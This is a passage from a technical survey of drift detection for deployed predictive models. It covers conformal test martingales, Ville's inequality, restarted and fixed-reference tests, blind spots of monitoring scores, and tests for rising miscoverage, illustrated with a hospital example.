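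*Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?* (Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle, 2026) compared ten detectors on 16 datasets. ADWIN found the most drifts and was among the fastest, but it was prone to false alarms. DDM and Page–Hinkley were slower but raised fewer false alarms.

The results for DDM probably conflict because it tracked the errors of different models. In these tests the model keeps learning, so its error rate can change without drift. On one simulated stream, Iovine and colleagues measured an average of 238,456 observations between DDM's false alarms with a naive Bayes classifier and 1,408 with a decision tree.

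In *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods*, Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2026) shuffled seven real datasets to remove any existing drift and then inserted a single change. They tuned each detector on the other datasets. When the change was gradual, DDM detected it in 69% to 89% of trials, depending on the type of drift, but only 4% to 8% of its alarms were correct. ADWIN detected 10% to 34% of the changes, and 3% to 10% of its alarms were correct. For SEED and STEPD, the two best detectors overall, 9% to 33% of alarms were correct. These percentages are low because each long stream contained only one real change, so even a modest rate of false alarms outnumbers the correct ones.

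A deployed predictor with a fixed threshold does not keep learning, so it lacks one source of the false alarms in these benchmarks. A detector's run length before a false alarm still depends on the predictor's pattern of misses, so an operator who wants to use one of these detectors would have to measure that run length on data known to be free of drift.

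## Testing exchangeability as the data arrive

If the data are exchangeable, the probability that a conformal test martingale ever raises an alarm is at most a level that the user chooses. Classical drift detectors lack this guarantee, which holds for any model and any data distribution. The method treats monitoring as a game in which a bettor bets against exchangeability at odds that are fair if the data are exchangeable, so a large gain is evidence that they are not. Vovk (2019), in *Testing randomness*, reviewed the online tests of exchangeability known at the time, all of which used conformal test martingales.

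### Conformal p-values

The monitor ranks each new score among all the scores so far. For scores S₁, …, S_t, the conformal p-value of the latest one is

p_t = (number of scores larger than S_t + U_t × number equal to S_t) / t,

where U_t is a fresh random number between 0 and 1, and S_t counts as equal to itself. If the new score is the third highest of 100, its p-value is a random number between 0.02 and 0.03. Small p-values mean high scores, and so labels that fit their inputs badly. Prinster and colleagues define the prediction set itself this way, as all the labels with a p-value above α. With a 90% target, a miss is therefore a case whose true label has a p-value of 0.1 or less.

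If the data are exchangeable, the p-values are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. The proof extends the counting argument for coverage. Each score is ranked among the scores so far. If there are no ties, the first score can only have rank 1, the second has rank 1 or 2, the third has rank 1, 2 or 3, and so on. This gives 1 × 2 × … × t = t! possible lists of ranks, and each list corresponds to exactly one ordering of the t scores. Under exchangeability all t! orderings are equally likely, so all the lists are too. The ranks are therefore independent, and each is uniform over its possible values. Given rank r, the random number U_t makes p_t uniform between (r − 1)/t and r/t, so p_t is uniform between 0 and 1 overall.

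### Betting on the p-values

The bettor starts with a wealth of 1. Before each case, the bettor chooses a betting function f, which is never negative and has an integral of 1 over the interval from 0 to 1. When the p-value arrives, the bettor's wealth is multiplied by f(p). After t cases it is

M_t = f₁(p₁) × f₂(p₂) × … × f_t(p_t).

If p is uniform, the average factor is the integral of f, which is 1, so the game is fair. It stays fair if the bettor chooses each function after seeing the earlier p-values. Wealth that starts at 1 and never goes negative in a fair game is a test martingale, and it is a conformal test martingale if the bets are on conformal p-values.

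The function f(p) = 2 − 2p is a bet that scores will rise. It doubles the bettor's wealth at p = 0, leaves it unchanged at p = 0.5 and reduces it to zero at p = 1. If a change occurs at the start and every p-value is then 0.2, each case multiplies the wealth by 1.6. Wealth that starts at 1 reaches 16.8 after six cases and 26.8 after seven, so a monitor with an alarm threshold of 20 would raise the alarm at the seventh case.

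### Ville's inequality

The level of 20 comes from Ville's inequality, named after the mathematician Jean Ville, who published it in 1939. For a test martingale and any level b,

P(M_t ≥ b for some t) ≤ 1/b.

To see why, suppose the bettor stops playing as soon as the wealth reaches b. Stopping early doesn't make a fair game profitable, so the average wealth at any time t is still 1. The wealth at time t is at least b if the bettor has stopped and at least zero otherwise. Therefore 1 ≥ b × P(the wealth reached b by time t). Dividing by b and letting t grow gives the inequality.

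With b = 20, the probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%, the same bound as for a single look at a time fixed in advance. The test is anytime-valid, meaning that this bound holds however often one looks and whenever one stops, so no Bonferroni correction is needed.

### Why the bettor must see only p-values

A bettor who could see the data themselves would seem to have an advantage, but a martingale built on the full data has no power against non-exchangeable data. The reason is easiest to see when each observation is 0 or 1. Suppose the bettor has wealth M, which will become a if the next observation is 0 and b if it is 1. Independent tosses of a coin are exchangeable, whatever the coin's probability θ of giving a 1. To control false alarms for all exchangeable data, the game must not favour the bettor for any coin:

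(1 − θ)a + θb ≤ M for every θ between 0 and 1.

This gives a ≤ M as θ approaches 0 and b ≤ M as θ approaches 1, so the bettor's wealth can never rise, whatever the data. *Testing exchangeability* (2021) proves this result for binary sequences. For general data, Bhattacharyya and Ramdas prove that a full-data martingale that is valid for every distribution detects a change at a fixed time with probability at most α, the permitted false-alarm probability.

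Betting on p-values avoids the problem because the bettor has less information. Suppose the scores are uniform between 0 and 1 and the first is 0.99. Anyone who sees that score knows the next will probably be lower and its p-value above 0.5, so for them the second p-value isn't uniform. But the first p-value is the random number U₁, which carries no information about the first score. The second p-value is therefore still uniform for a bettor who sees only p-values, whatever the distribution of the data. Ville's inequality requires the game to be fair only given the information the bettor uses.

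The restriction also applies to any score that the monitor learns from the data as they arrive. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas describe a score that is 0 for every observation seen before and 1 for anything new. With continuous data, the latest observation would always rank highest, so the bettor's wealth would grow even without drift. Their own method learns only from earlier ranks.

*Testing exchangeability* instead avoids the problem by using an e-process, a non-negative quantity whose expected value is at most 1 no matter when one stops. Ville's bound still holds, even though the expected next value of an e-process, given the past, may exceed its current value.

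### What a quiet period costs

In a fair game, the average wealth stays at 1, but the typical bettor loses. With the bet 2 − 2p and uniform p-values, the logarithm of wealth changes at each step by an average of

∫ log(2 − 2p) dp = log 2 − 1 = −0.307.

After 1,000 steps without a change, the typical wealth is about e^(−307). The average is still 1 because a tiny fraction of possible histories lead to enormous wealth.

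If the p-values then drop to 0.2, each step adds log 1.6 = 0.470 to the logarithm. The logarithm has to rise by 307 to recover the earlier loss and by another 3 for the bettor's capital to reach 20, which takes about 660 steps. Random variation in the quiet period changes this by about 70 steps either way. If the change had come at the start, seven steps would have been enough.

The delay grows in proportion to T, the number of observations before the change. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas prove that this can happen even if the bettor has chosen exactly the right betting function for the coming change. In their example, the delay is at least 9% of T.

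An older remedy is to measure growth from a more recent starting point. The conformal CUSUM procedure raises an alarm when wealth has grown by a factor of γ since its lowest point, and the conformal Shiryaev–Roberts procedure adds up the growth since every earlier time. Both guarantee an average run length of at least γ, but neither guarantees a low probability of ever raising a false alarm. *Validity and efficiency of the conformal CUSUM procedure* (2024) proves that both are valid, whereas a similar CUSUM procedure that uses e-values instead of p-values can lose its guarantee. With γ = 10,000 and the bet 2 − 2p, CUSUM needs about 20 steps to raise an alarm when each p-value is 0.2, no matter how long the quiet period was.

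These procedures can still detect a change slowly if the bettor divides the money among several bets. In another example by Bhattacharyya and Ramdas, half the money starts on a bet that suits the coming change and half on a more cautious bet in the wrong direction. The first bet loses more before the change, so it has almost no money left when the change comes. If the change comes after about √γ observations, the detection delay is at least of order √γ, although a delay proportional to log γ is possible.

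### Restarted martingales

Bhattacharyya and Ramdas start a new martingale at every observation. This is like dividing an initial wealth of 1 among infinitely many betting accounts, where account k holds a share w_k in cash until betting starts at observation k. The bets in every account are fair, so the total wealth is also a test martingale and Ville's inequality applies. An account where betting starts just after the change has lost nothing on the observations before it.

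The only drawback is that each account starts with a small share of the money. If the shares are proportional to k^(−1.1) and add up to 1, the account that opens after 1,000 quiet steps starts with about 1/21,000. That account has to grow by a factor of about 420,000 to bring the total to 20, which takes 28 steps at p = 0.2.

| Quiet steps before the change | Steps to detection, one martingale | Steps to detection, restarted |
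|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 12 |
| 100 | 72 | 23 |
| 1,000 | 660 | 28 |
| 10,000 | 6,500 | 33 |
| 100,000 | 65,000 | 39 |

Restarting detects a change faster unless the change comes very near the beginning, when it is slower. The delay now grows with log T, because log(1/w_T) does. If every account starts with 1 instead of a share, the same construction guarantees an average run length.

To reach the optimal delays of log T/KL and log γ/KL, the bettor must also choose the best bet without knowing how the data will change. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas divide the stream into short blocks and estimate from each block which ranks have become more common. In the next block, they reorder the ranks so that the more common ones come last, and spread the money over many functions that bet on high values. They also use shares that shrink only slightly faster than 1/k, because shares proportional to k^(−1.1)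 would make the delay about 10% longer.

Their simulations test a simpler version with a fixed bet. The mean of normally distributed data rose by 1.2 standard deviations after T observations, and monitoring continued for another 5T observations. For T = 1,000, the restarted method detected 86% of the changes, with a median delay of 37 observations, while the version without restarts detected none. In 1,000 streams of 2,000 observations with no change, the restarted method raised false alarms in only 0.1% of streams, well below the permitted 5%.

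For T = 250, however, the restarted method detected only 28% of the changes, even with 1,250 observations to work with, probably because the new data had become most of the reference set.

### Contamination of the reference set

Each new score joins the reference set that later scores are ranked against. After a change, this set gradually fills with post-change data, so later scores look less unusual. Podkopaev and Ramdas had already observed this effect when Shaer, Bar and colleagues (2026) called it test-time contamination in *Testing For Distribution Shifts with Conditional Conformal Test Martingales*. They simulated 300 observations without a change, followed by 2,000 whose mean was one standard deviation higher. The p-values moved away from 0.5 at the change and then gradually returned towards it.

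The size of the effect depends on how much old data there is. Suppose a new score would have a p-value of 0.2 against the old scores alone. Against the other new scores, its p-value averages 0.5. With T old scores and r new ones, the average is therefore

0.2 + 0.3 × r/(T + r).

If the p-values follow this average, the single martingale in the example needs about 870 steps instead of 660 to detect the change that follows 1,000 quiet steps. The restarted version still needs 28, because it raises the alarm before the new data make up 3% of the reference set. Contamination is therefore most harmful when the change comes early or is too small to detect quickly. After only 10 quiet steps, contamination increases the restarted version's delay from 18 steps to about 36.

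### Keeping the reference set fixed

Ranking every new score against only the original calibration set would break the independence of the p-values, because random error in that set affects all of them, just as it affects coverage. If the set is unrepresentative, the p-values skew toward high or low values even without drift, and a bettor who notices the pattern can profit from it.

With n reference scores, the average p-value without drift typically differs from 0.5 by about 1/√(12n). A bettor who knew the size and direction of this bias could increase log wealth by about 1/(2n) per step and would reach a wealth of 20 after about 6n cases. That would take 15 weeks at a hospital with 500 calibration patients and 200 new labels a week. A bettor who must learn the bias from the data takes longer, but still reaches 20 eventually. In simulations by Shaer and colleagues, this naive method exceeded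 its 5% limit on false alarms even with large reference sets, and did worst with small ones.

#### A fee for every bet

Shaer and colleagues solve the problem by charging the bettor for the uncertainty about the reference distribution. A standard result, the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, limits how far the distribution of n reference scores can be from the true one. With probability at least 1 − δ, the two cumulative distribution functions differ nowhere by more than

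ε = √(log(2/δ)/(2n)).

Apart from a scaling constant, the betting factor becomes

1 + η(p − 0.5) − |η|ε,

where η is the size and direction of the bet. Without drift, an unlucky reference set can move the average p-value at most ε away from 0.5, so the average gain from the bet is at most |η|ε. The fee cancels it, and the game no longer favours the bettor.

The guarantee is weaker than that of an ordinary conformal test martingale. The probability of a false alarm is at most α for all but a fraction δ of reference sets. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (Liu, Prinster and Orabona, 2026) gives the bound across all reference sets as α + (1 − α)δ. Most of the simulations by Shaer and colleagues use α = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, which makes this bound 14.5%.

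In those simulations, which used 1,000 reference scores, the fixed-reference test detected sudden and gradual changes faster than a standard conformal test martingale given the same initial data. Shaer and colleagues also monitored an image classifier as they switched from clean photographs to photographs with 15 kinds of corruption, such as blur or noise. The score was the entropy of the classifier's predicted probabilities, which measures the classifier's uncertainty and requires no labels. The fixed-reference test was faster with 500 or more reference images, but not with 100, because its correction for the limited reference sample was then too large.

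The fee also means that the bettor cannot expect to profit from drift that moves the average p-value by less than ε, however long the monitor runs. For the hospital's 500 calibration patients, ε is 0.055 when δ is 0.1. Group B makes up a tenth of the patients, and if its scores tend to be high, its average p-value is already below 0.5. Even if that average fell to zero, the hospital-wide average would fall by less than 0.05. The test would therefore miss a complete loss of coverage in group B, unless chance error in the reference set also happened to lower the average p-value.

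A long quiet period is a problem for this test too, because every bet now carries a fee. Shaer and colleagues limit the losses by skipping small bets. Liu and colleagues found that 4,000 quiet observations lengthened the test's median delay about ninefold. Their own version, which combines the fee with restarts, detected changes two to five times faster after 4,000 to 8,000 quiet observations. Its delay grows with the logarithm of the quiet period's length, which is again the best possible rate.

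#### Exact odds instead of a fee

Kuang and Xia (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales*, avoid the fee by calculating the exact odds. The n reference scores divide the number line into n + 1 slots. Suppose t − 1 new scores have arrived, and N_j of them fell in slot j. Without drift, the next score is equally likely to land in any of the n + t gaps between the scores seen so far. Slot j contains 1 + N_j of these gaps, so

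P(next score falls in slot j) = (1 + N_j)/(n + t).

With nine reference scores, each slot starts with a probability of 1/10. If the first new score lands in the top slot, the probability that the next one lands there rises to 2/11. A bettor at these odds can't profit from an unlucky reference set, because the odds adjust to it. The probability of a false alarm, averaged over reference sets, is at most α, without the extra δ.

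However, the odds also adjust to real drift. If the change comes at the start of monitoring, the expected signal at step t shrinks in proportion to (n + 1)/(n + t). With 1,000 reference scores, it halves after about 1,000 new cases. Drifted cases thus contaminate the odds instead of the reference set. Kuang and Xia prove that every distribution-free test has limited power for a given number of reference scores. Even so, their test reached 80% detection sooner than the fee-based test in every simulated setting they took from Shaer and colleagues.

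### Choosing the bet

Any betting function keeps the false-alarm guarantee, but the speed of detection depends on how well the function suits the change. If the p-values have density h after a change, a bet f increases log wealth by an average of ∫ h(p) log f(p) dp per step. This average is largest when f = h, where it equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence of h from the uniform distribution. For example, if h(p) = 2 − 2p, the best bet is also 2 − 2p. Log wealth then grows by an average of 0.193 per step, and wealth takes about 16 steps to reach 20.

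A common choice is the linear bet 1 + η(p − 0.5). Setting η = −2 gives 2 − 2p, the strongest possible bet on small p-values. The average factor of a linear bet depends only on the average p-value. If very small and very large p-values both become more common but the average stays at 0.5, the average factor is still 1, and a bettor typically keeps losing.

*Betting on Moments* (Hallberg Szabadváry, 2026) illustrates this with p-values from a beta distribution with both parameters equal to 0.3. Their mean is 0.5, the same as the uniform distribution's, but their variance is 0.156 instead of 0.083. With the bet 2 − 2p, log wealth would fall by about 1.27 per step, four times as fast as without drift. If these p-values came from ranking new scores against the old ones, 28% of them would be below 0.1, so coverage would have dropped from 90% to 72%. Something similar could happen in the hospital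 if group A's scores fell while group B's rose.

A bet on the spread responds to this kind of change. Hallberg Szabadváry uses Legendre polynomials, a standard family of curves that average zero over the interval, so that adding a multiple of one to 1 gives a valid betting function as long as the result stays non-negative. The first gives the linear bet. The second gives

f(p) = 1 + η(6p² − 6p + 1).

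With η = 0.5, the factor is 1.5 at either end and 0.75 in the middle. With the beta-distributed p-values, log wealth rises by about 0.17 per step, and wealth reaches 20 in about 18 steps. The third and fourth polynomials give bets on skewness and tail weight.

Kuang and Xia bet on how far a score is from the reference median. When the standard deviation of normally distributed scores doubles, the average p-value stays at 0.5, but the average of their distance measure rises from 0.5 to 0.70. In their simulations, this bet detected symmetric changes that Shaer and colleagues' test, which uses the average p-value, almost never detected within the time allowed.

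#### Combining bets

A user who doesn't know what kind of drift to expect can split the money between bets. With half on the mean and half on the spread, total wealth is always at least half of what either bet alone would have produced. In the example with p-values of 0.2, making up that factor of two takes one or two extra steps.

Hallberg Szabadváry multiplies the bets together instead, which can also exploit changes in several features at once. His method considers five sizes for each bet, including zero. At every step it spreads a small fraction of the wealth evenly over all combinations, so new bets keep receiving money, much as they do with restarts. But four polynomials give 625 combinations, so the best one receives very little after a change. Adjusting each polynomial's bet separately avoids this, and in his tests it worked almost as well as tracking every combination.

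He tried the separate adjustment on a random forest that predicted the quality of white wines and then received red ones. The model's average error was 0.49 points on the quality scale for white wines and 0.81 for red. The table shows the median number of red wines before an alarm, over 3,000 runs.

| Alarm level | Bet on the mean | Bets on the mean and the spread |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 86 | 83 |
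| 10,000 | 125 | 112 |
| 1,000,000 | 165 | 141 |

At a level of 100, the extra bet sped up detection by only three wines, because the change mainly affected the mean. On a related test with the same wines, a bet on the spread alone produced far less evidence than a bet on the mean.

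## Changes that a monitoring score cannot show

Even the best bet makes money only if the p-values stop being uniform. Some changes in the data leave them uniform, and then no conformal test martingale on that score can detect the change, however large it is. The argument has four steps:

1. The monitor has access to the data only through the scores. Each p-value is the rank of a score, and the bettor's wealth depends only on the p-values.
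2. Suppose the examples are independent, the score function is fixed, and the scores have the same distribution after the change as before. The scores are then i.i.d., and so exchangeable, even though the examples are not.
3. Exchangeable scores produce independent, uniform p-values.
4. Every bet on such p-values is fair. By Ville's inequality, the probability of ever raising an alarm is at most α, just as it would be without a change.

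The argument holds only if successive scores are independent. If they began to resemble each other, each could keep its old distribution, but the p-values would no longer be independent and a bettor might profit. The argument also applies to tests with a fixed reference set and to any other monitor that receives only the scores. MAPIE's *Exchangeability Testing*, the guide to a Python library for conformal prediction, advises users not to treat the absence of an alarm as confirmation that no shift has occurred.

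If the monitor uses the same score as the prediction sets and the distribution of that score hasn't changed, overall coverage can't have changed, because it depends only on that distribution. Coverage within groups may still have changed.

### A large shift that leaves coverage intact

Hallberg Szabadváry (2026) constructed a drastic change of this kind in *Conformal Blindness*. An input x and an outcome y are normally distributed with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation 0.5, so the best prediction of y is x/2, with a standard error of 0.87. The score is the true density of y given x, which ranks examples the same way as the distance |y − x/2|. Each simulation used 10,000 examples from this distribution, followed by 10,000 with different means.

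In one simulation, the means of x and y moved to (2, 2). The best prediction became x/2 + 1, so the old predictions were on average 1 too low. Intervals using the old threshold would have covered about 69% of outcomes, down from 90%. The bettor's wealth rose above 10²⁵⁵.

In the other, the means moved to (20, 10), almost eight times as far. The old and new data formed two separate clusters, but the wealth did not grow, so the monitor missed the change. The best prediction was still x/2, and the errors had the same distribution as before. This is a pure covariate shift, so coverage remained at 90% for every input and the intervals did not become wider.

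Hallberg Szabadváry concludes that conformal test martingales detect only the shifts that disrupt the predictor's guarantees. That is reasonable for overall coverage. His example also preserves conditional coverage, but only because the predictor uses the true relationship between x and y, even at inputs near 20, where there is no training data. A random forest trained on inputs near 0 would predict roughly the same outcome at 20 as at 3, so its errors would grow and the monitor would probably raise an alarm. He leaves open how often practical models have shifts the monitor misses, and suggests that completely undetectable shifts may be rare in flexible models.

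### Changes that cancel between groups

The hospital's third drift is harmful. Coverage rises from 93% to 95% in group A and falls from 63% to 45% in group B, while overall coverage stays at 90%. Whether a monitor can detect this depends on what it records.

If patients arrive independently, a monitor that records only hits and misses cannot detect this drift, however many labels it collects, because each patient has a 90% chance of being a hit both before and after the drift. Wang and Abraham (2015), in *Concept Drift Detection for Streaming Data*, made the same objection to DDM, a detector that tracks a model's overall error rate. In their example, 20 of every 100 cases belong to a minority class, such as defective products. After the drift, the model recognises 5 of them instead of 15, but it also wrongly flags 5 good products instead of 15, so it still makes 20 errors. They instead track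 four rates, two for the true classes and two for the predicted ones, but each rate adds its own false alarms.

A monitor that records whole scores can detect some drift that leaves coverage unchanged, because equal coverage fixes the distribution of scores at only one point, the threshold. Suppose one in five of group A's misses and four in five of group B's have extreme scores, far above the threshold. The drift then raises the share of patients with extreme scores from 4.2% to 5.3%, although the share of misses stays at 10%. If the monitor distinguishes hits, ordinary misses and extreme misses, the earlier rule for an average run length of ten years gives a delay of about 4,900 labels, or six months.

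Monitoring whole scores is useless only if the changes in the two groups cancel at every score. That would be a coincidence, but partial cancellation can delay an alarm by months. An alarm can also be delayed when only a small group changes, because scores from everyone else dilute the change. Giobergia, Pastor and colleagues inserted drift into randomly chosen subgroups of artificial data and found that common detectors may miss it if the subgroup is small (*A Synthetic Benchmark to Explore Limitations of Localized Drift Detections*, 2024). In *Detecting Interpretable Subgroup Drifts* (2024), a detector that searches through subgroups did better than detectors that track overall performance when the affected group was small.

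### The visible and invisible parts of a shift

Between a shift that a score shows fully and one that it doesn't show at all, there are many that it shows in part. Hallberg Szabadváry (2026), in *Information-Geometric Blind Spots of Conformal Test Martingales*, measures the two parts with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Let P and Q be the distributions of examples before and after the shift, and P_S and Q_S the corresponding distributions of scores. Then

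KL(Q‖P) = KL(Q_S‖P_S) + average over s of KL(Q(· | s)‖P(· | s)),

where the average runs over the scores s that occur after the shift. The first term on the right is the visible part, the change in how often each score occurs. The rest is invisible to the monitor, because it is a change in which examples have a given score. (Hallberg Szabadváry writes the split with P and Q exchanged, but the same rule holds in both directions, and this direction determines the detection delay.)

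In the Gaussian example, the shift to (20, 10) has a total divergence of 200, none of which is visible to the monitoring score. The shift to (2, 2), which the monitor detected, has a total divergence of 2.67, of which about 0.26 is visible. The best achievable detection delay is inversely proportional to the visible divergence, so a perfect score, which would make all 2.67 visible, could have detected this shift about ten times as fast.

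A monitoring score can miss a large change in the data, as an experiment with images shows. Hallberg Szabadváry trained a simple classifier that recognised handwritten digits with 92.6% accuracy. He monitored the highest probability it gave to any digit, a score that needs no labels. When the images changed from digits to letters, the bettor's wealth grew exponentially. When he chose letters whose scores matched those of the digits, the wealth behaved as if the digits had continued.

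This failure is harmful, unlike the one in the shift to (20, 10), because a set of digits can never contain the right answer for a letter, so coverage would be zero. The monitor's score does not depend on the true label, so its distribution can stay the same while coverage changes. The experiment proves only that such a shift is possible, since unselected letters were easy to detect. Still, it means that someone who knows the score could deliberately evade the monitor.

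### Scores for prediction and scores for detection

A good score for prediction keeps the sets small by separating the true label from the wrong ones, while a good score for detection separates new examples from old ones. *Offline changepoint localization using a matrix of conformal p-values* (2025) proves that the best score for detecting a change with a conformal p-value is the likelihood ratio, Q(z)/P(z), which measures how much more common the example z has become. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas prove that a score reveals the whole divergence only if it determines this ratio.

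Detecting drift and making good predictions can require completely different scores. For the shift to (20, 10), the log-likelihood ratio is 20x − 200, so the best detection score is simply x. The best prediction score, |y − x/2|, is statistically independent of x. A monitor of x would raise an alarm almost at once, even though coverage had not fallen for any input. It could never detect a concept shift that leaves the input distribution unchanged, even if coverage fell to zero.

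Each shift also needs its own score. For the shift to (2, 2), the likelihood ratio ranks examples by x + y instead of x. Hallberg Szabadváry warns that a likelihood-ratio score removes the blind spot in only one direction.

An operator normally knows neither the new distribution nor the time of the change. *Conformal changepoint localization* (2026) notes that the ideal score for locating a change depends on both, and proposes approximations. In one simulation from *Offline changepoint localization using a matrix of conformal p-values*, the mean of 1,000 observations moved from −1 to 1 after the 400th. With the true likelihood ratio, the 95% confidence set for the time of the change ran from 359 to 435. With a ratio estimated from the data, it ran from 324 to 424, about a third wider. The loss was modest, but the data had only one dimension and the whole record was available. An operator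 monitoring live data has to choose a score before seeing much of the new distribution.

A learned score can also invalidate the guarantee. *Distribution-free changepoint localization after sequential change detection* (2026) requires that the observations ranked by the monitor remain exchangeable given everything used to build the score. A score trained beforehand on separate data meets this condition.

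The method of Bhattacharyya and Ramdas, which learns from earlier ranks, also keeps its guarantee. In theory it loses nothing if the initial score gives every possible example a different value. But the proof depends on a histogram that becomes finer extremely slowly. For a monitor that limits the probability of false alarm, the published schedule keeps the histogram at a single bin until about 10¹¹¹ observations, and the method learns nothing from a single bin. A practical version would need finer bins than the theorem covers.

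*Testing for concept shift online* (Vovk, 2020) uses 9,298 scanned digits to show that the choice of score affects which changes are easy to detect. The first score compared each image's distance to the nearest image of the same digit with its distance to the nearest image of any other digit. Using only the first distance made it easier to detect changes in how people wrote each digit, but harder to detect changes in how often each digit appeared.

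### The price of several scores

An operator who doesn't know which change to expect can monitor several scores, most simply by adding them together. In the Gaussian example, Hallberg Szabadváry added a measure of how far the whole example lies from the old mean, and the monitor then detected the shift to (20, 10). But the sum is still a single score, and there are changes it cannot show.

Running a separate martingale for each score avoids this but requires a Bonferroni correction. With ten scores and a 5% limit on false alarms, each martingale has to reach 200 instead of 20. If its wealth starts at 1 and grows at a steady rate, reaching 200 takes about 1.8 times as long as reaching 20. The extra scores are worth adding if one of them shows at least twice as much of the change as the original score.

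Averaging the wealth of the ten martingales avoids the correction if they all bet on the same p-values, but it isn't generally valid when they use different scores. Each game is fair to a bettor who knows only that game's p-values, and the p-values from another score can reveal more about the data. Choe and Ramdas (2024), in *Combining Evidence Across Filtrations*, demonstrated the problem with simulated exchangeable coin tosses. They stopped a conformal test martingale at the first run of five zeros, a rule that depends on the tosses themselves. The average wealth was 1.39, whereas a fair game would have given at most 1.

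Their correction makes averaging valid, but under their default formula a martingale has to reach about 950 before it counts as 20. An alarm at a fixed level doesn't need this correction, because its error guarantee holds whatever else the operator observes. For raising alarms, separate martingales with a Bonferroni correction therefore lose less evidence.

### Adding the group to the score

For the hospital's third drift, the most useful extra information is group membership. The monitor can include it by adding a constant to every score in group B, large enough to place them all above the scores in group A. The distribution of the new score then determines each group's share of patients and distribution of scores, so changes in the two groups can no longer cancel out. Even if the monitor used only hits and misses within each group, the run-length rule would give a delay of about 1,200 labels,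 or six weeks, instead of six months.

The score can miss a change if the bet is poorly suited to it. Group B occupies only the top tenth of the ranks, and changes within that tenth barely affect a bet on the average p-value. The score also changes with the mix of patients, so the clinic takeover would set off an alarm even though coverage in both groups stayed the same. Ranking each patient only within their own group, which Vovk suggests for features such as sex, removes this sensitivity to the mix and leads to the group tests in the next section.

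Either approach protects only the groups that the hospital records and chooses in advance. If inpatients in group B lose coverage while outpatients in the same group gain it, the group's overall scores may not change, and the monitor would not detect the loss.

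## Testing for lost coverage and finding its cause

A conformal test martingale can raise an alarm even when every group has kept its coverage, as might happen after the clinic takeover. Someone then has to find out whether anything is wrong. Podkopaev and Ramdas argue that an alarm should instead mean that the model's performance has worsened.

### Harmful and benign drift

Podkopaev and Ramdas call drift harmful if it raises the model's expected loss by more than a tolerance that the user sets in advance, and benign otherwise. If the loss is 1 when a prediction set misses the true value and 0 when it contains it, the expected loss is the miscoverage rate. With a tolerance of 5 percentage points, drift that lowers coverage from 90% to 84% is harmful, and drift that lowers it to 87% is benign.

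Their main reason is that an unnecessary alarm can lead to delays and needless retraining. They add that the usual categories of drift don't separate harmful changes from harmless ones. In one of their examples, a class shrinks from 70% of cases to 30%. If the two classes are far apart, the model can still distinguish them, so its accuracy hardly changes. If they overlap, such a label shift can raise or lower the error rate, depending on the original class shares. Real drift may also fit none of the categories, as when a disease becomes more common during an epidemic while mutations change its symptoms.

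Podkopaev and Ramdas also simulated conformal test martingales on a classifier built for data in which one class made up 25% of cases. That class grew slowly from 10% to 45% in one stream, a benign shift, and from 50% to 85% in another, a harmful one. The martingales behaved similarly in both. When the data had already shifted before monitoring began, the martingales did not grow, because a stream that is equally shifted throughout is exchangeable. These martingales used a simple bet without restarts, so newer versions would probably detect the gradual changes sooner. No bet can detect the constant shift, which can be found only by comparing the stream with data from before deployment.

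Whether a drift counts as harmful also depends on whose losses the user averages. By overall coverage, the clinic takeover is harmful, although no patient's chance of a correct set has changed. In the hospital's third drift, coverage in group B falls from 63% to 45%, but gains in group A keep overall coverage at 90%, so the drift is benign by the same measure.

### A test for rising miscoverage

The test that Podkopaev and Ramdas propose compares two confidence bounds:

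1. Before deployment, measure miscoverage on labelled cases that played no part in training or calibration, and compute an upper bound U on the true rate.
2. After each new label, compute a lower bound L_t on the average miscoverage rate since deployment. This bound has to be time-uniform, which means that with high probability it is correct at all times at once.
3. Raise an alarm when L_t > U + ε, where ε is the tolerance.

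Suppose U is too low with probability at most δ₁, and L_t is ever too high with probability at most δ₂. If both bounds are correct and there is no harmful drift, then L_t ≤ deployed rate ≤ original rate + ε ≤ U + ε. A false alarm therefore requires at least one bound to fail, so the probability of one over the monitor's whole life is at most δ₁ + δ₂. This holds for any kind of drift.

The lower bound on the miss rate comes from a betting method. For each candidate rate m, a bettor wagers that the true rate is higher. Each label multiplies the bettor's wealth by 1 + λ(z − m), where z is 1 for a miss and 0 for a hit, and λ is the size of the bet. If the true rate is m or less, the wealth isn't expected to grow, and Ville's inequality limits the chance that it ever reaches 1/δ₂. The lower bound is the smallest m for which the bettor's wealth has not yet reached 1/δ₂. This method assumes that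 the rate stays constant after deployment. For a rate that keeps changing, Podkopaev and Ramdas use an empirical Bernstein bound on the average rate.

In their simulations with 1,000 baseline cases, the upper bound was about 2.5 percentage points above the measured error rate. They allowed a further tolerance of 5 points and monitored up to 2,000 cases from each of 20 shifted distributions. The test using betting bounds was the most powerful. On handwritten digits with a 10-point tolerance, only shifting the image sideways consistently raised an alarm, even though a person would consider it the least harmful of the distortions tested.

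For prediction sets, they used an image classifier with a miscoverage limit of 10% and a tolerance of 5 percentage points. They added three levels of fog to the photographs, and only the thickest consistently triggered an alarm. When they lowered the miscoverage limit to 5%, the sets became larger and the fog reduced coverage less, but the thickest level still triggered an alarm. If thinner fog triggered no alarm, that means only that the test had not established a coverage loss of more than 5 points.

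*Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) extends the test to models that adapt during deployment, and *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) modifies it for settings with few labels.

### Harm that comes late

When the rate changes during deployment, the test tracks a running average, which includes the whole quiet period before the change. Suppose the hospital knows that its miscoverage was 10% and sets the limit at 15%. After a quiet year with 10,400 labels, the clinic takeover raises miscoverage to 22%. After r more labels, the running average is

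(10,400 × 0.10 + r × 0.22) / (10,400 + r).

This exceeds 15% only when r reaches about 7,430, which takes 37 weeks. Tighter confidence bounds would not help, because the true value of the quantity being tested is within its limit until then.

Podkopaev and Ramdas describe a remedy that starts a new test at every label and raises an alarm when any of the tests does. If each test has false-alarm probability δ, the method runs for an average of at least 1/δ labels before a false alarm. A δ of 5% guarantees an average of only 20 labels, and a guarantee of ten years would require a δ of about 0.001%. The computing time also grows with the square of the number of labels. In a comparison by Prinster and colleagues, the method took between 82 and 216 seconds per dataset, while a martingale procedure with the same kind of guarantee took less than one second.

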